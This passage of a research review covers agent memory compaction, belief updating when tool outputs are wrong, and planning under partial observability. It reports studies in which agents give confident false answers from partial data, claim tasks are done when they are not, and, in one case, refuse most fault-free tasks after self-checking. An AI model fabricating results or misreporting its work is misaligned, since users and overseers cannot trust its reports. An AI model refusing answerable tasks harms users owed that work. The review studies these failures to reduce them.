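Other methods accept that the summary will be incomplete. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose when to compact its history. At regular intervals, the agent gets a short list of criteria and decides whether to compact now. For example, it should compact if it has just finished part of the task, but wait if it is in the middle of a derivation. The summary is no more complete, but the agent is less likely to need the missing information.

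Timing matters because a summary can also help by clearing away false starts. When one small model worked on olympiad problems and compacted its history at fixed intervals, its answer changed from wrong to right 1,486 times after a summary and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Models need criteria for when to compact, since some did so at bad moments or hardly ever when given only the option.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, train a model to cope with its own summaries. (Another paper from 2026 uses the name RECAP as well.) Reinforcement learning usually rewards only success at the end of a task, which may come long after the summary that decided it. RECAP also penalizes the difference between what the model does with the summary and what it would have done with the full history:

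D = KL( π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history) )

Here π(· | x) stands for the probabilities the model gives to its next words after reading x, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, equal to zero if they are identical. In training, Jiang and colleagues add up the KL over all the words the model writes until the next compaction or the end of the task.

The penalty rewards the model for writing summaries that change its behaviour less, which helps to preserve information. It also trains the model to act more as it would with the full history when it has only the summary. This training can't recover a fact missing from the summary. If the summary doesn't show which account is right, the agent can at best learn to look it up or make a good guess. Copying the behaviour of a model with the full history also copies its mistakes, so RECAP rewards success at the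 task as well.

| Remedy | Compared with | Measured effect | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list of constraints | Summary alone | Constraints kept rise from 1–12% to 90–95% | Instructions are kept |
| Deletion by structure | A fresh session for each task | Within 3 points on four benchmarks | User's messages are kept; the agent must look up the rest again |
| Check against the next steps | Ordinary compaction | +1.3 to +8.8 points | The system restores what the next few steps need |
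| Full history in a file | Ordinary compaction | No gain; one model about 14 points worse on research papers | The agent can recover it if it looks |
| Agent chooses the moment | Fixed intervals, in mathematics | +1.5 to +7.2 points on average | Lost, but at a better time |
| Training with RECAP | Training on task success alone | +4.6 points in search, +4.3 in coding | The summary may lose less; the agent copes better with what is lost |

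The gains can't be compared because the tests used different models, tasks and baselines. The check against the next steps was tested on models with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and RECAP on one with 4 billion. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the strongest models did no better with any of the alternatives tested than with an ordinary summary, but the experiments didn't test a separate list, a check against later steps or special training. Of these three, the list has the clearest case for use with stronger models, since even Claude Opus 4.6 left out about one rule in six.

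## How well do language-model agents plan when their observations may be wrong or incomplete?

An agent can have a complete record of its work and still be wrong about what happened. A tool may return "done" when it did nothing, a web page may be out of date, a camera may show only part of a room, or the agent may misreport what a tool returned. In theory, this is the easier kind of uncertainty, because an agent that remembers what it observed can plan from its belief state. But to calculate that belief state, the agent needs some idea of how often its sources are wrong, and it then has to act on the result.

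### How much "done" tells an agent

Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time. The tool returns "done" after 99% of successes, but also after 60% of failures. Then

P(failure | "done") = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0300 / 0.9705 ≈ 0.031

So "done" only lowers the probability of failure from 5% to about 3%. If a job has 20 independent steps like this one and the tool returns "done" for all of them, the chance that at least one failed is 1 − 0.969²⁰, or about 47%. An agent that records each "done" as a success will be certain that the whole job succeeded, and it will be wrong almost half the time. If the tool doesn't return "done", there is still a 32% chance that the step worked, so an agent that repeats a payment without checking may pay twice.

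Let c be the effort a check takes and L the loss the agent avoids by finding a failure, measured in the same units. If checks are always right, a check after a single step has a 3.1% chance of finding a failure, so it is worth making when L is more than about 32 times c. One check of the whole job at the end has a 47% chance, so it is worth making when L is more than about twice c. The agent should therefore leave steps that it can still repair to the check at the end, and separately check any step whose damage it can't undo later.

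Querying the same tool again may not provide new evidence. If the second result is independent of the first, another "done" lowers the probability of failure from 3.1% to 1.9%. If the tool makes the same mistake every time, the probability doesn't change. For example, reloading an out-of-date page from the same cache returns the same out-of-date information.

### Tools that fail without an error

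Real services often return wrong results without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered set with a status code that means success. One count was 691 times too large. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh and Gopalan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools and found 91 silent failures, 77 of them in the services or in the code that connects agents to those services.

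Agents notice plausible but wrong tool results much less often than explicit errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on 24 multi-step tasks, inserting one fault into each run. When the tool returned an error, the agent treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20–60%, the agent treated it as a problem in 58.8% of runs.

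Even the lower figure overstates how well the agents tell wrong results from correct ones, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked correctly. If one result in twenty were silently wrong, only about 10% of the results that such an agent questioned would be wrong. Adding an instruction to check every result made no difference for the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, the only models Kraishan tried it on.

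Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied agents' final answers to users. They tested four models in 2,100 runs with faults in files, databases and web services. The agents gave a confident false answer in 15% of runs where the system denied them access, but in 38% of runs where a tool returned only part of the data. One agent that received only half of the rows reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the true total was $48,750.

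To test whether the content of the tool's reply affected how often agents gave false answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced false answers overall, but not when data was missing without notice, since an agent can then add up half the rows without knowingly inventing anything.

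The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps, but their results may be compatible. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers rose from 17% to 26% when agents had to act without writing out their reasoning first. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed problems 9 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action 10 points more often but recovered no more often. However, even Kraishan's non-reasoning models were told to work step by step, whereas Kaynar and colleagues' agents had to act directly. In two of Kraishan's three pairs, DeepSeek and Qwen3, the models also differed in their training. The third pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, where the gap in noticing problems was 6 points and wasn't statistically significant in every analysis. Kraishan also counted only what an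 agent wrote after seeing the result, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

### Agents that know and answer anyway

Dip and colleagues studied noticing a fault separately from acting on it. Their agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, but the catalogue sometimes ignored or misread a condition. Repeating the query didn't help, because it returned the same wrong number each time.

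A program can detect many such faults without knowing the right answer. Suppose the agent asks for human liver samples. The number of human samples from the liver plus the number not from the liver must equal the total number of human samples. If there are 100 human samples and the catalogue ignores the word "liver", it returns 100 for each of the first two counts, which add up to 200 instead of 100. The check takes two extra queries.

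Dip and colleagues then varied what happened after a failed check. The table shows, for runs with a fault, the percentage in which the agent reported a wrong count.

| What the agent gets | Seven open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The count, with no check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| The count and a warning | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| The same, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
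| No count, because the surrounding program withholds it | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The warning lowered the open-weight models' average stated confidence from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43, but most of them still gave the number. That may be a sensible guess for a model that hasn't been told it can abstain. Permission to abstain helped a lot on average, but not for every model. With permission, the seven models' error rates ranged from 0% to 59%.

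GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception to the finding that agents ignore warnings. Without a warning, though, it was the most easily misled, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily find the fault by itself. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to run the check themselves, they gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of runs with a fault. But their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92% to 20%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

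Withholding the count prevents wrong answers but rarely leads to right ones. If a quarter of tasks have a fault, the open-weight models answer 67% of all tasks with this safeguard, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without it, they answer 90%, and 24.6% of those are wrong. At that fault rate, the safeguard is better overall if a wrong answer loses more than about a sixth of what a right answer gains. It also needs a check that can detect the fault. On six new kinds of fault, wrong answers fell only from 61% to 25%, and right answers fell by half.

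A second model that judges the results still needs evidence. When the judge could block a result but was given only the result itself, 71% of answers were still wrong, compared with 6% when it was also given the extra queries. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, which combined a stronger model with checks in code, had the same difficulty. It cut false answers from 17% to 11% overall, but only from 38% to 32% when data was missing. The monitor ran only after an error appeared, and a truncated table produces no error.

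Warnings are more useful when the agent has another way to get the answer. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test in which warnings that also listed alternative tools raised the success rate from 10.9% to 28.1% on ToolMaze, a benchmark designed to include such alternatives.

### Contradictions and false reports

An agent may also fail to revise a belief after a correct observation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases from a simulated household in which an agent's reasoning had ignored what it had just seen. Researchers questioned the agent before and after it acted, and again after the observation. The agent's belief still conflicted with the new observation, a failure the paper calls "belief inertia". Because the study selected only cases where the agent had ignored something, its results can't be used to estimate how common this is.

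Some false reports come from the agent itself. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents made three-dimensional shapes with computer-aided design software. Agents given a single attempt claimed to be done in 153 of 156 cases, but only 64% of these claims were correct. In 22 cases, the shape looked valid but failed a requirement that the agent had claimed to meet. When agents had to measure the shape before claiming success, there were 5 such failures. These agents claimed success less often, in 81% of cases, but 96% of their claims were correct.

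An agent that later reads its own claim may mistake it for an observation. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for storing conclusions from noisy observations as plain facts. In the 20-step job, an agent with such a memory would treat all twenty conclusions as certain, although each has only a 97% probability of being right. *EvoBelief* (2026), which has agents state testable beliefs, guards against this mistake by counting a failed prediction as evidence only if the environment's actual output, rather than the agent's summary of it, shows the failure.

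### Planning actions that test a belief

An agent can be wrong about what its actions do as well as about what it has observed. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that always lands one square too far to the right. Told to go to (1, 2), it goes to (2, 2) and hits something. An ordinary planner concludes that there is an obstacle and tries another route. It would do better to try a few harmless movements, compare where the arm should be with where it is, and then aim for (0, 2) so that the arm lands on (1, 2).

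Their method, InfoSeeker, is a cycle of prompts:

1. The model reviews its history and plans actions that would test its understanding of the environment.
2. It carries out these actions, and a second prompt asks it to extract what they showed.
3. It uses these findings to plan the task itself, and acts.
4. If the task isn't finished, it starts again, up to a limit of 100 actions.

Fang and Ke built a text-based benchmark with 11 settings and compared InfoSeeker with four planners (ReAct, AdaPlanner and two versions of LLM³) that revise their plans only after seeing how they turn out. In the five settings where everything worked as expected, InfoSeeker did about as well as the others. The table shows success rates in the other six settings. "Best other" is the highest rate among the four planners in that setting.

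| What is wrong or hidden | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm misses by a fixed distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Paint container is dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Robot's steering is reversed | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
| Robot's inventory is unknown, one stack of blocks | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
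| Robot's inventory is unknown, several stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on that task was only 10 points. InfoSeeker still did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, and its tests seem to explain why. When Fang and Ke told the other planners on the single stack that the environment might be unreliable, the best of them still reached only 28%.

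InfoSeeker did worse with several stacks, perhaps because the tests used up actions that the longer task needed. It tests before every plan, without estimating whether a test is worth the actions it uses. Both models are now several generations old, so these success rates are weak evidence of what current models would achieve without such prompts.

### A separate record of what is known

InfoSeeker leaves the agent's beliefs in the model's text, while another design keeps them in a separate program that updates them after each observation. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton et al., 2025) applies this second design to robots whose cameras capture only part of a scene. Its system, BKLVA, keeps a list of facts such as "the drawer is empty" and marks each as true, false or unknown. GPT-4o answers questions about these facts using the camera images. A conventional planning program then chooses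 the robot's actions, including some whose only purpose is to gather information.

Like Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's household robot, BKLVA makes plans without branches and replaces them when something unexpected happens. It assumes that whenever the robot looks, it will find what suits the plan, for example that the drawer is empty. Zhao and colleagues compared BKLVA with three systems in which a model did the planning, on tasks with real photographs and simulated robot actions. Each system had ten attempts at each task.

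| System | Move cups, all visible | Clear out a closed drawer | Find and weigh hidden boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKLVA | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-4o plans directly from images | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o describes the images, then plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o labels the facts, then plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The last two systems could plan well enough when everything was visible, so hidden information seems to be a large part of the difficulty, although the tasks with hidden objects also take more steps. BKLVA differs from those two systems in that it marks facts as unknown and uses a conventional planner, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference matters.

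BKLVA handles missing observations but not wrong ones. It assumes that GPT-4o's answers about the images are correct, and a fact marked as known never becomes unknown again. If GPT-4o wrongly reports that a drawer is empty, nothing prompts the robot to look again. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the three values with probabilities.

In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a program uses Bayes' rule to update a set of probabilities, the belief state, after each observation. The language model sees only the current belief state, without the history. The method was tested with GPT-4o on the tiger problem, with each game starting from one reading. Given only that reading, GPT-4o always opened a door at once and chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. It did the same when it kept a description of its beliefs in words. With the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 more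 times on average and chose correctly in 38 games. This is close to what an agent would do if it waited until the readings for one door outnumbered those for the other by two.

Other results make the advantage less certain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the same system again for another comparison, it chose correctly in only 21 of 25 games (84%). They also tested a simulated attack on a computer network, a larger task with 64 possible states. The differences in reward there were too small to distinguish from chance, and the version with beliefs in words had the highest average, though it chose less consistently when different histories led to the same probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder could afford only a small part of the tests they had planned, and they call the results suggestive.

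A separate program is also only as reliable as its assumptions. If it assumes that "done" always means success, it will calculate a 100% probability that all 20 steps of the job worked, even if some failed. The tiger problem specifies the error rate, but for a real tool someone has to estimate it. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tries to learn the environment's rules from observations alone, with help from a language model. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses numerical beliefs only to rank what to try next, and describes them as uncalibrated. *PABU* (2026) trains the model itself to keep a short belief state in words, which requires no explicit probabilities but also provides no number to check.

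The case for a separate record of beliefs is therefore strongest when there are few possible states, the rules are known and the main problem is missing information. Beliefs written as text are more flexible. InfoSeeker's model, for example, could suggest that the paint tubes were mislabelled, a possibility that a fixed list of states would have had to include from the start. Neither comparison between the two designs used a model newer than GPT-4o, and newer models may keep better track of their beliefs in text. But newer models still need outside evidence, since a wrong count that looked just like a correct one misled GPT-5.6 Sol in 89% of runs. A belief state with a realistic error rate for the catalogue could have shown that two more queries were worth making, although it couldn't have revealed the error from the count alone.
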